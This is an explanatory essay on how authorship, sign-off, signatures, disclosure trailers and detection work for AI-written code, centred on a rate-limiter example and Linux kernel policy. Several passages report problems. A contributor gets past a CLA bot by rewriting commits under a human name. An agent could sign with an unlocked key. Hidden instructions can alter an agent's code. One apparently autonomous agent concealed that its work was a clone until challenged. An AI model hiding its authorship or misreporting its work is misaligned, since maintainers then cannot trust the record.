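# Separating authorship from attestation in AI-written software

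## Who writes, who submits and who vouches for code

Software attestation means stating that something is true of a piece of software, under a name or key traceable to whoever makes the statement. A programmer attests when she certifies that she has the right to contribute a change, and a company's build server attests when it signs a record of the source files it compiled. Hardly anyone who runs a program reads its code, so users and buyers rely on such statements. Most of the customs around them developed when people wrote the code. A large share of code is now produced by AI agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human input between steps. If someone wants an explanation of a change six months later, the agent's session will have ended.

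### One change, from prompt to release

A shop runs a web service, and its customers' programs place orders by sending requests to one address, POST /api/orders. A single badly written program could send thousands of requests a second and slow the service for everybody, so the shop wants a rate limit, a cap on how often each customer may call. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) uses this job as its worked example and limits requests with a token bucket. Each customer has a store of tokens that refills at a steady pace, every request uses one, and the server refuses requests from a customer who has run out. The developer who owns the job is called Ada here, after her login, "ada".

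Ada asks a coding agent to do the task and to check the team's guidelines first. The agent reads them, writes rate_limit.py, runs the tests and reports that the token bucket is in place. This takes just under twenty minutes in the paper's illustrative log. The change is then recorded as a commit in the project's repository, which stores its files and their history. Git, the program that keeps most such histories, creates the commit when either Ada or the agent runs a command.

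One of them then opens a pull request, a proposal on a hosting site such as GitHub to add the commit to the project's main line. Automated tests run on it, and a colleague, Ben, reviews it by reading the changed lines. He may ask for a lower limit before he approves it. The merge then adds the commit to the main line. Many teams set the hosting site to block a merge until someone has approved it and the tests have passed. A build service turns the merged source code into a file that a server can run. The release puts that file into use, and the new limit applies to customers.

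### What a commit holds

Git stores a commit as a short text. Ada's might look like this, with shortened and partly invented values:

```
tree 9c1e07a
parent 1b94ebd
author Ada <ada@myorg.com> 1775639444 +0000
committer Ada <ada@myorg.com> 1775639444 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 U1NIU0lH...
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Rate-limit POST /api/orders

Add a token bucket so that one customer cannot flood the service.

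Assisted-by: coding-agent
Signed-off-by: Ada <ada@myorg.com>
```

The "tree" line points to a snapshot of all the project's files, and the "parent" line points to the previous commit. The author is supposed to be whoever wrote the change, and the committer whoever recorded it. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that a stranger sent by email. The message follows a blank line and explains the change to human readers. The structured lines at the end of the message are called trailers, and each has a key and a value. The optional "gpgsig" block is a cryptographic signature.

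A commit's author and committer fields are free text that Git copies from the user's settings file without checking. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, a study of 5.9 billion commits, treats the author line as a claim that nothing in the commit verifies. Unrelated people commit under the name "root", and impostors reuse the names of well-known developers. An agent on Ada's laptop normally picks up Ada's settings, so her name goes into the author line whether or not she wrote any of the code. Trailers are no more reliable. Morrison (2026), who proposes stricter trailers in *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, writes that a Signed-off-by line "is whatever the committer types".

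Git computes a commit's identifier, a fingerprint known as a hash, from the tree, the parents, the author, the committer, the timestamps and the message. Changing even one letter of the author's name later therefore produces a different identifier, whether the original name was true or false.

Nobody can fake the optional signature just by typing. A signer first generates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Her software combines the private key with the bytes of the commit to produce the signature. Somebody else's software can then check the signature against the bytes and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly those bytes, so changing even a comma makes it fail. The check doesn't show who was at the keyboard or whether that person had read what she signed,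 and a separate record has to connect the key to a person. Kainan and Hershman make the same distinction for signed statements in general, where a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the content but not whether the content is true or complete. If Ada's key sits unlocked on a laptop where the agent runs commands, the agent can sign with it, and the signature will verify as Ada's.

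### Six claims about one rate limit

By the time the limit goes live, people and machines may have made six different claims about it. Everyday phrases such as "Ada's code" or "a signed release" conflate several of them.

| Claim | Usual bearer | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| "This produced the code" | Whoever or whatever wrote it | The author line; for AI, sometimes a trailer such as Assisted-by |
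| "I may lawfully submit it" | The contributor | The Signed-off-by trailer, a promise under a short standard text, the Developer Certificate of Origin |
| "This key signed these bytes" | The holder of the key | The commit signature |
| "I read it and approve" | A reviewer, usually someone other than the author | The approval on the pull request |
| "This file was built from that source" | The build service | Signed build provenance, for which SLSA sets requirements and Sigstore supplies signing tools |
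| "I will answer for it" | The developer or maintainer in charge, and the employer | Seldom in the repository; job roles, contracts and the law |

Any of these can hold when the others fail. If the agent copied its token bucket line for line from a competitor's private code, Ada's signature on the commit still verifies, but she had no right to submit the code. Ben may approve the change in good faith and miss that the limit also locks out the shop's own warehouse. A build record can be flawless even if nobody reviewed the source.

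Authorship is the fact of who or what produced the code, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone records it or signs the code. An attestation is a claim about a piece of software, made by an identified party who stands behind it. Ada's promise about her right to submit and Ben's approval are personal attestations, because a named human makes each of them. The build service's record is a machine attestation, because a system issues and signs it automatically. Commit signatures are harder to classify. A valid signature shows that a key signed some bytes, but the key's holder may have meant that they wrote the code or that they checked it, or their laptop may simply sign commits by default. The meaning depends on each team's convention, and many teams have never agreed on one.

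The promise to answer for the code involves two more terms, accountability and liability. Accountability means being identifiable, having to explain a decision, and bearing consequences for it. If the limit turns away paying customers on the busiest day of the year, Ada's manager can trace the approval to her through the repository and will ask why she gave it, and her standing at work may suffer. An operator can also identify an agent's session and prompt a model for an explanation, but the session bears no consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A party can be liable without having made any of the other claims. The shop, for example, may owe its customers money although none of its directors has ever opened the file.

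### Why the claims used to travel together

When Ada typed her own code, she could make most of the claims without extra work. She knew which lines she had copied and from where, so she could certify her right to submit them. The key was her own, she had read the code as she wrote it, and she would be at her desk the following week if it broke. Other people did only the second reading and the build, so trusting the change essentially meant trusting her. Kainan and Hershman describe the usual controls as built for a person who stayed with the change: the commit names an author, the reviewer questions a colleague, and the later audit goes back to the same colleague.

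Using an agent separates these bundled roles. The agent writes the code and Ada submits it, certifying its origin even though she may have no way of knowing it. The signature comes from a key that both of them can use. The reviewer may also be a machine. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. The token bucket can therefore be submitted, certified, signed and reviewed without any human ever having understood it.

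Even recording what produced the code is harder than it looks. Kainan and Hershman point out that an agent includes a model, a harness (the program that runs the model and gives it tools), the tools themselves and outside servers. An ordinary commit identifies none of these. A malicious tool, or a hostile instruction hidden in a page the agent read, can change the code without leaving any sign that a reviewer could spot in the changed lines. Morrison proposes separate trailers for the responsible human or organisation, a bot acting under delegated authority, and the AI model, which would hold no key and could attest to nothing. His proposal is an individual's draft and has no formal status as a standard.

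Programmers have always pasted in code they half understood, forgotten what they wrote, and changed jobs. Git lists author and committer separately because the person who records a change is often not the one who wrote it. An agent's work also leaves more behind than Kainan and Hershman suggest when they call agents ephemeral. As they note, harnesses already keep transcripts, which is more than most human authors leave, though they find no dependable link from the transcript to the commit. Some of the contrast between human and agent authors is therefore a matter of degree. The new difference seems to be that a departed human author had usually understood the change at some point and chosen to put her name to it, whereas nobody may ever have done so for an agent's change.

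### How much code AI writes

Google's figure is probably the best known. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generates 75% of its new code and engineers approve it. The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The percentage covers only new code, not the much larger body of older code that Google runs. Pichai made two of the claims in the table, that AI produced the code and that a person approved it, but gave a number only for the first. That number does not show how closely the engineers read what they approved.

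Anthropic reported a higher figure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, saying that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or say what share goes into use without human revision. In May, the company had put Claude's share of merged code at over 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. The September figure therefore seems to continue a steep rise, though it may be measured in different units.

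The amount of code each engineer produces affects who can vouch for it. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, from the same filing, that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to 30 September 2026 was more than 45 times the average for 2024. Anthropic had earlier reported an eightfold rise for the second quarter, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because lines of code measure quantity over quality, a limit that also applies to the newer figure. Comparing the two figures does not give a reliable growth rate, because the earlier one described a typical engineer and the later one is an average, which a few people running many agents could pull up. If a colleague of Ada's used to read 200 of her lines a day, he would face 9,000 at 45 times the volume. Anthropic expects human review to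 become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

Public code gives lower figures, partly because researchers can count only the agent work that somebody has marked. Amplifying (2026), which keeps a daily index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub as of 1 December 2026 and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of them. The true share is higher by an unknown amount. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counts only pull requests opened by bot accounts, and notes that many people submit an agent's work from their own account. *Agentic Much?* (2026) counts projects instead. It looked for traces such as co-author lines in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of them had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. This measures how widely the tools have spread, so a project where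 agents do nearly everything counts the same as one where they help occasionally. The January version of the paper also found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than commits by humans alone, so the agents' share of commits will tend to understate their share of the code.

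## Certifying the right to contribute

Suppose Ada's shop wants to contribute its rate limiter to the open-source web framework it uses. The maintainers need to know that they may lawfully distribute her code under the project's licence, but they cannot check where every line came from. Many projects therefore ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Ada does so under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) by adding a Signed-off-by line to her commit message.

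### The four clauses

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, adopted the certificate in 2004 in response to a lawsuit. The SCO Group, which claimed to own the older Unix system, had sued IBM the year before for allegedly putting Unix code into Linux, and later demanded licence fees from businesses that used Linux. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, wanted every future change to include a record of who had vouched for its origin. SCO lost its claim to the Unix copyrights in 2010, but its case against IBM did not end until 2021.

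A contributor who signs off certifies one of the first three statements below, and always the fourth:

- (a) She created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the licence indicated in the file.
- (b) It builds on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets her submit the work with changes.
- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to her directly, and she has not modified it.
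- (d) She understands that the contribution is public, and that the project may keep and pass on the record of it, including her name and email address, indefinitely.

Git adds the sign-off line when someone runs "git commit --signoff", but the line doesn't show which clause the contributor had in mind. In the kernel, each maintainer who passes a patch (a proposed change) up towards Torvalds adds another sign-off, so a patch usually arrives with a chain of names. The certificate contains no promise that the code works or that the contributor understands it. Much of the argument about AI is about whether people should read those promises into it.

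### Contributor licence agreements

Some projects instead ask for a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a contract that grants the organisation behind the project a licence to use the contributor's work. It often covers patents as well, and some agreements let the organisation release the work under different terms later. The DCO gives the organisation no such extra rights, because the code comes in under the project's ordinary licence. Ada would sign a CLA once, before contributing, and it would cover code she hasn't written yet, including code that a future agent writes for her, whereas under the DCO she makes a new statement with every commit.

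The Python Software Foundation requires a CLA and uses a bot to check for it. In March 2026 the check failed on a change that a contributor, csm10495, had made with GitHub's Copilot agent. csm10495 raised the problem in *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, assuming that an AI co-author had caused it. Another participant examined the commits and found that the bot checks the author line and ignores co-author trailers. The agent had listed itself as the author and the human as co-author, and the check failed because the agent had no agreement on file.

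The contributor got past the bot's permission check by rewriting the commits, and the participant who had found the cause advised others to have their agents commit under the human's name from the start. Rewriting the commits made the record of authorship less accurate and did not change the contributor's right to submit the code. Other participants considered the co-author line a distraction. They asked whether the contributor regarded the code as their own work and could grant the rights the agreement requires, neither of which a bot can test.

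### How the kernel arrived at its rule

Kernel developers disagreed about AI long before they had written rules on it. Stable kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman at first refused all output from AI tools unless someone could prove that the training data was compatible with the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License. Posting as gregkh, he added that the Developer Certificate of Origin already covered the matter, but people didn't seem to understand where the tools' output came from. By 2026 he seems to have been using AI himself to look for kernel bugs, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). He submitted fixes with a note asking reviewers to verify everything independently.

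The dispute spread in the summer of 2025. In June, Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer who works at Nvidia, said in a conference talk that he had used an AI model to generate a kernel patch. Corbet's *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025) reports that this surprised even the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* reports that the patch also made the kernel slower in some respect, although others had reviewed and tested it. Kernel patches need a sign-off, but the sign-off did not show the maintainer how Levin had produced the code.

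Levin then proposed instructions for coding assistants, and other developers objected that the project needed a policy for people first. Some feared that contributors would paste a reviewer's questions into the model because they couldn't answer them. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, argued that nobody could enforce a ban. The exchange that mattered most for the certificate began when Michal Hocko asked how a maintainer could know whether a patch met the Linux Foundation's guidance on AI. Under that guidance, contributors should make sure that the tool's terms do not restrict the output and that the output contains no third-party material they lack permission to use. Levin answered that this is what the submitter's sign-off is for. Steven Rostedt wanted the documentation to add that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it.

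Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and reports on the project, thought the answer made some sense but might not reassure maintainers, because the person submitting AI-written code probably can't judge its copyright status any better than they can. His reasoning seems right to me, and the problem he identifies is the weak point in every later policy that relies on the sign-off.

Torvalds opposed special rules for AI. In autumn 2025, Dave Hansen of Intel drafted guidelines for all code-generating tools that, he wrote in *Documentation*, contained "no new or unique rules". In January 2026, another maintainer complained that the draft understated the danger of low-quality AI patches. Torvalds replied in *Documentation* (2026) that the people who send such patches will never label them, and that documentation is for good actors. He wanted the guidelines to treat AI as just a tool.

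By then the kernel's leading developers had met at the Maintainers Summit in December 2025. They agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS reports that Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. He first put the rules in the kernel's README, the introductory file for newcomers. Corbet worried that they would grow until they dominated a file meant for humans, so Levin moved them to a separate document in the second version of *README*. Corbet wrote that he would apply it unless someone objected strongly, and a few weeks later he reported that nobody had. Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, and it shipped with Linux 7.0.

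The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, ensure that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off, and take full responsibility for the contribution. The DCO's four clauses do not include the duties to review the code and take full responsibility. The companion *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* go further by requiring contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the submission without a detailed review.

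A later addition to the rules covers agents that find bugs. The agent should try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, and commit it with a detailed message but no sign-off. It must never send anything itself. The agent can therefore do nearly all the work of authorship, but the certification is left for a person to add. In autumn 2026 the developers dropped a separate requirement to name AI help in an Assisted-by trailer, but they kept the sign-off rule.

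### Where other projects differ

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which hosts SLSA and Sigstore, began debating a similar policy in April 2026. Stephen Augustus (justaugustus), a member of its technical council, proposed it in *Add AI Contribution Policy for OpenSSF Technical Initiatives* (2026), which was still open in mid-May. By default, the proposed policy bars contributions with no human in the loop, meaning that nobody directed the work and reviewed the specific output. Bots the foundation had already authorised are exempt. A project may permit other autonomous work if it limits the agent to specified actions, names a maintainer responsible for the arrangement, makes the agent identifiable, and can revoke the permission.

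OpenSSF's draft relies on the DCO as "the formal accountability attestation", so one reviewer, Andrew McNamara, wanted the draft to state that agents must not sign off. Augustus wasn't sure. If AI is a tool like any other, he asked, what is the material difference between a human running the sign-off command and an agent running it under that human's guidance? The reply was that maintainers take the sign-off line as a signal that a human has guided and reviewed the change, and that it loses this meaning once agents add it automatically.

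Augustus has a point about the mechanics, since a person can authorise a tool to type her name. But the project wants evidence that she paid attention, and an automatic line doesn't provide it. A ban doesn't fully solve this, because the text looks the same whoever typed it, but it does give maintainers grounds to act when they discover that an agent signed off. Several other foundations have sided with the kernel. The OpenJS Foundation's *AI Coding Assistants Policy*, for example, also reserves certification for humans, and applies its terms even to projects that don't use the DCO.

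QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, uses the same certificate but reached the opposite conclusion. In 2025 its maintainers decided to decline contributions believed to contain AI-generated content. They reasoned that contributors must understand the copyright and licence status of what they certify, and that the law on AI output is too unsettled for anyone to do so. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, an overview from mid-2026, still lists both projects as having outright bans, along with the operating system NetBSD. NetBSD is a little less strict than that, since it presumes AI-generated code to be "tainted" but allows it with written approval from the core developers.

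RedMonk, an analyst firm, surveyed 86 organisations and found that most of those with a formal policy permit AI-assisted work. Complete bans are concentrated among low-level system projects where reviewers have the least time. This suggests legal doubt is only part of the reason for banning AI code, since the same copyright law applies to projects with plenty of reviewers.

### Who owns what a model writes

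People often confuse two doubts about who owns the agent's output. Someone else may own part of it, in which case Ada needs their permission. Or it may have no owner, so she needs no permission but has no copyright to license.

American law supports the second possibility for code that a model writes with little human input. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The ruling leaves open how much a person must contribute when she uses AI as a tool. The US Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report, which concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to make her its author, at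 least with the technology available then. She can still own the parts she wrote herself, her changes to the output, and a creative selection or arrangement of it. The Office decides case by case whether such contributions qualify.

If Ada gave the agent one sentence and accepted the result unchanged, she probably owns no copyright in rate_limit.py in the United States. If she rewrote half of it, she may own the copyright in her half. This matters for licences such as the GPL, which let anyone use the code but require those who distribute modified versions to share their source. That requirement is a condition of the permission to copy, and nobody needs permission to copy code that has no copyright owner.

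Poor records of which code AI wrote would make it harder to sue over GPL violations in Linux. The Copyright Office expects applicants to separate their own work from AI-generated material, and American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue over it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that the GPL on Linux will become unenforceable if nobody can tell which parts AI wrote. This overstates the problem, because thousands of people hold rights in kernel code they wrote over three decades. AI-written additions do not cancel those rights, and a developer can still sue over her own lines.

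The worry is more serious for a new project that agents write almost entirely. Red Hat, which sells Linux and other open-source software, suggests in *AI-assisted development and open source* that a copyright notice may be inappropriate on a wholly AI-generated file until human changes make it copyrightable. It proposes that such projects use a very permissive licence in the meantime. XBR's stricter *AI Contributors Policy* excludes code for which the human only wrote prompts, partly because the project might be unable to license it.

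The other doubt is that the output may belong to someone else, because models can reproduce passages of the code they trained on. Red Hat accepts that this happens but considers it manageable. It says that in the substantiated early cases of copying by GitHub Copilot, users had typically coaxed the tool into it, and that the company has since seen no credible evidence of widely used tools systematically reproducing substantial passages. That is some reassurance about how often copying occurs, but it does not help Ada much with a particular file, because a single copied function would make her certificate false.

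A contributor has some ways to check whether she has the right to submit AI-written code. The OpenInfra Foundation's *AI Policy* tells contributors to turn on features that flag or block output resembling public code, and to make sure that the tool's vendor claims no rights in the output. These features cannot match code that has never been public. Asking the agent isn't dependable either. During the OpenSSF debate, McNamara described a presumed autonomous agent that offered work to a Microsoft project, claiming it had already been building something similar. The maintainer accepted the work, which turned out to be a clone made in reaction to the original. The agent admitted the connection only after someone challenged it.

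### Can Ada truthfully sign?

Clause (a) combines a statement about creation with a statement about rights. If Ada designed the limiter with the agent and rewrote some of the result, she created it "in part", which is all the clause requires. If she only typed one sentence, the answer depends on what "created" means, and the certificate doesn't define it. She probably created nothing in the copyright sense, but in the everyday sense, a person who makes something with a powerful tool has arguably still made it.

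Ada's right to submit the code depends on where the agent's output came from. If the code copies no one's work and no one owns it, she can submit it without holding the copyright. If the agent reproduced someone else's code without permission, her statement is false, however careful she was. Clause (a) lacks the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge" found in clause (b), so she is making an unqualified statement about a process she didn't see.

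Clause (b) fits less well, though it looks more lenient. It requires earlier work under a suitable licence, and Ada generally can't name any earlier work, let alone its licence. Being unaware of a problem doesn't mean she knows that a licence applies. If a matching tool identifies the source, she can read the licence and follow its terms, which makes the clause usable.

Clause (c) requires that another person has already certified the code. An agent is not a person, so Ada cannot pass on its output as she would a colleague's contribution. The clause matters more for the maintainers above her. If they forward her patch unchanged, they can truthfully certify that she certified it, which adds their names to the record without anyone learning more about where the code came from. Clause (d) causes no difficulty as long as a human signs.

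Red Hat answers the whole objection by pointing to the DCO's purpose. It argues that nobody has ever read the DCO as requiring every line to be a human's personal creative expression, and that developers have always signed off on routine code that copyright doesn't protect. Red Hat writes that "the real point of the DCO is responsibility." The contributor believes she has the right to submit the work, and maintainers may expect her to have done some checking first. Red Hat acknowledges a commercial interest in the success of AI.

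The reply deals well with the claim that AI code can never qualify, since the words "in part" and the long practice of signing off on unprotected code both support it. It is less convincing on copied code, because it turns clause (a)'s flat statement into a statement of belief. Taking responsibility for code also doesn't establish its origin. Ada can promise to fix the limiter and answer questions about it without knowing where the agent found the algorithm. One participant in the OpenSSF debate similarly observed that the legal right to submit something is only loosely related to knowing what it is.

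For now, projects are adding the promise of responsibility outside the certificate, whose terms forbid changes to its text. The kernel does this in its document on coding assistants. OpenInfra's policy, which the foundation revised in September 2026, defines the sign-off as a statement that a human takes responsibility for the entire commit, including the AI-generated parts. Signing off under the same certificate can therefore commit Ada to more in one project than in another, so she has to read each project's rules to find out what she is promising.

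## Disclosing that AI wrote the code

Ada's sign-off covers her right to submit the rate limiter, but the framework's maintainers can't tell from it whether she or an agent wrote the code. Many projects therefore ask contributors to disclose AI help, usually in a line of plain text attached to the change. Projects disagree about where that line belongs and whether it should be required.

### Where the note goes

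Ada could disclose the agent's role in several places, and each suggests something different about who deserves credit and who will answer for the code.

| Form | Example | Credit | Responsibility | Where readers find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted-by trailer | Assisted-by: LLM | Ada wrote it with help | Ada's | The commit |
| Co-authored-by trailer | Co-authored-by: Copilot | Ada and the AI wrote it together | Looks shared, though only Ada can answer | The commit |
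| Generated-by trailer | Generated-By: LLM (Claude) | The AI produced it | Depends on the project's rules | The commit |
| Pull request note | "An agent wrote most of this change" | Whatever Ada writes | Ada's, if she opened the request | The hosting site |
| Project documentation | A README stating that agents wrote all the code | Covers the project as a whole | Tied to no particular change | The project's files |

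Before AI agents existed, programmers used Co-authored-by to credit a second person who had worked on a commit, and GitHub shows both names beside it. Apache's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft of contributor guidance, still describes a co-author as another person who contributed meaningfully. A model doesn't fit that description. Someone investigating a broken commit can ask either author about it if both are human, but only the human author if the other is Copilot.

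Assisted-by makes a weaker claim. The Linux kernel documentation published with Linux 7.0 asks for the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. It gives this template, followed here by an example from a later patch to the same rule:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Agents may not sign off kernel patches, so the Assisted-by trailer records the AI separately from the line in which a human certifies the commit. The trailer can also list programs that analyse C code, such as Coccinelle and sparse, but not ordinary tools such as compilers and editors. "Assisted" can understate the AI's role, though, since the same word covers an agent that corrected Ada's spelling and one that wrote the whole limiter.

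Generated-by is more direct about who did the work. DebOps, a project for managing servers that run the Debian operating system, accepts a plain "Generated-By: LLM". Contributors may add the model's name and explain in the commit message how the tool helped, for example by drafting tests. Because the wording is fixed, a program can find the line automatically, but it can't check whether the line is true.

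A note in the pull request leaves room for explanation, but Git doesn't store pull request descriptions. Someone who later clones the repository will get the trailers but not the notes, unless the project has copied the notes into its commits. A statement in the documentation is stored with the code and suits a project that agents write almost entirely, but it doesn't show which changes were made by agents and which by people.

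Projects also set different thresholds. The *AI Contribution Guidelines* from Coder, a company that makes development environments, require a note only when AI generated most of the pull request. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, requires one whenever AI tools helped. Ada's limiter needs a note under either rule, but if the agent had suggested just a few lines of it, only Kubernetes would require one.

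### How Copilot became a co-author

In March 2026, version 1.110 of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, introduced a setting called git.addAICoAuthor that could add a "Co-authored-by: Copilot" line to a developer's commits. It had three values. With "off", the default, the editor added nothing. With "chatAndAgent", it credited Copilot when a commit contained code generated through the chat feature. With "all", it also credited Copilot for the short completions AI suggests while a programmer types.

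It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, then submitted a change that made "all" the default setting. Dmitriy Vasyura, a member of the VS Code team, merged it on 16 April without a release note or any other notice to users. Microsoft began rolling out the change on 22 April in version 1.117. The editor could now add Copilot as a co-author to the work of developers who had never touched the setting.

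The new default exposed a bug: the editor credited Copilot with completions it had not generated, even for people who had disabled the editor's AI features. The editor added the trailer after the commit message window had closed, so nobody could see or delete it before committing. One developer discarded a message that Copilot had drafted, wrote a new one by hand, and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

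Microsoft narrowed the default to "chatAndAgent" in version 1.118, a week after the first rollout. It then returned the default to "off" in version 1.119, scheduled for 6 May, and made the switch that disables AI features disable the trailer too. Vasyura apologised on the forum Hacker News for approving the change without enough scrutiny. He explained that some customers expect the editor to label AI-generated code and that many similar tools already do. The team planned to ask for users' consent before adding any trailer and to consider replacing Co-authored-by with Assisted-by.

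A default setting and a bug produced the trailer in the mislabelled commits, but it looked exactly like one typed on purpose. Readers would naturally have taken it as the developer's own admission that Copilot had helped. It was not an attestation, because no identified party had chosen to vouch for it. Removing it was also awkward, because a corrected commit gets a new identifier.

Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* takes its headline from a complaint about the episode. The fear is understandable if a client or employer forbids AI tools, because the false trailer would look like written proof of a breach.

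People noticed this bug quickly because they object when a tool gets credit for their work. A missing trailer doesn't annoy anyone in the same way, so omissions can continue for months.

### A project where agents wrote everything

Nobody can normally count the missing labels without knowing who wrote the unlabelled commits. One exception is a mathematics project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Agents translated a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. They wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean in the finished library and made every commit in the repository, while the human supervisors set objectives, resolved discrepancies with the published proof and audited the result.

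The researchers then checked how many of the repository's 2,778 commits showed any sign of an agent. Accounts named after agents had made 464 of them, and another 324 had a human author and an agent in a co-author trailer, for a total of 788 commits (28.4%). The other 1,990 had a human author and no sign of an agent, so anyone relying on the Git history alone would have classified most of the repository as human work.

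Most of the early commits didn't disclose that AI wrote the code because agents ran in terminals on the researchers' own computers and added no trailers. They used whatever Git credentials they found there, just as the agent on Ada's laptop picks up her name. The team later set up separate bot identities and configured its tools to add co-author lines. Nobody was hiding anything, and the paper states that agents wrote all the code. The contributors would have willingly followed a rule requiring disclosure, but most of the early commits would still have lacked it unless somebody had also configured the software.

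This figure comes from one research project and depends on when the team changed its settings. Using it to correct other counts, such as Amplifying's index of public pull requests, would be a mistake, because there is no reason to think other teams forget their labels at the same rate. The safer conclusion is that a missing label is very weak evidence of human authorship, even among people with nothing to hide.

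### Detecting agents after the fact

Software may be able to recover missing labels from the commits themselves. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. They identified the work of five coding agents, recognising Claude Code by its co-author trailer and the other four by their account names. They then removed those signatures, masked other mentions of the tools, and trained detectors to distinguish the agents' commits from the rest. They tested the detectors on repositories that were not used in training.

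The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A maintainer deciding about individual commits also needs a cut-off score above which the detector flags a commit, and she needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are right. At a cut-off chosen on separate data, the best precision was only 0.332.

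Out of 1,000 flagged commits, therefore, about 332 would be the work of agents and 668 would belong to people. The detector would also miss half of what it was looking for, because it found only 49.7% of the agent commits. Agents accounted for 5.9% of the commits in the test, so it would have to scan about 11,300 commits to produce those 1,000 flags. The full count, worked out from the paper's figures, looks like this:

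| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an agent's | 332 | 336 | 668 |
| Labelled as human | 668 | 9,986 | 10,654 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,322 | 11,322 |

The detector wrongly flags only 6% of human commits, but human commits are so common that false alarms outnumber correct flags two to one. If agents had written half of the commits, the same error rates would give a precision of about 89%. Precision will therefore tend to rise as agents write more code, even if detectors do not improve.

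Some of the 668 commits counted as false alarms may have come from agents, because Horikawa and colleagues labelled a commit "human" whenever they found no recognised sign of an agent. A perfect detector run on the Lean repository would have flagged the 1,990 unlabelled commits, and this scoring would have counted every one as an error. The true precision could therefore be higher than 0.332, but nobody can say by how much. People who deliberately remove signatures may also commit differently from those who leave them in, which a test on masked signatures can't reveal.

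The detectors relied mostly on the commit message. In the typical repository, Claude Code's median message had 73 words, compared with 10 for humans. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the best detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Ada could probably avoid detection by asking her agent to write short commit messages.

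The same detector also struggles with new agents. When trained without any examples from Claude Code, it scored 0.524 on that agent's commits, barely better than chance. Keeping it current would require labelled commits from each new agent, but those labels are what the detector is supposed to provide. A coding tool's defaults can also affect the results. A second detector, trained once and never updated, had an AUC for Copilot that fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 the following May, then recovered to 0.78 by August. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's commits contained its usual template text.

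Detection can still help a maintainer short of time decide what to read first, because a flagged commit is more than five times as likely as an average one to carry an agent's signature. But it is a poor basis for accusing anyone. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer of an open-source media player who closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, saying it was probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI had been used only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the commits contained no evidence that could settle the dispute.

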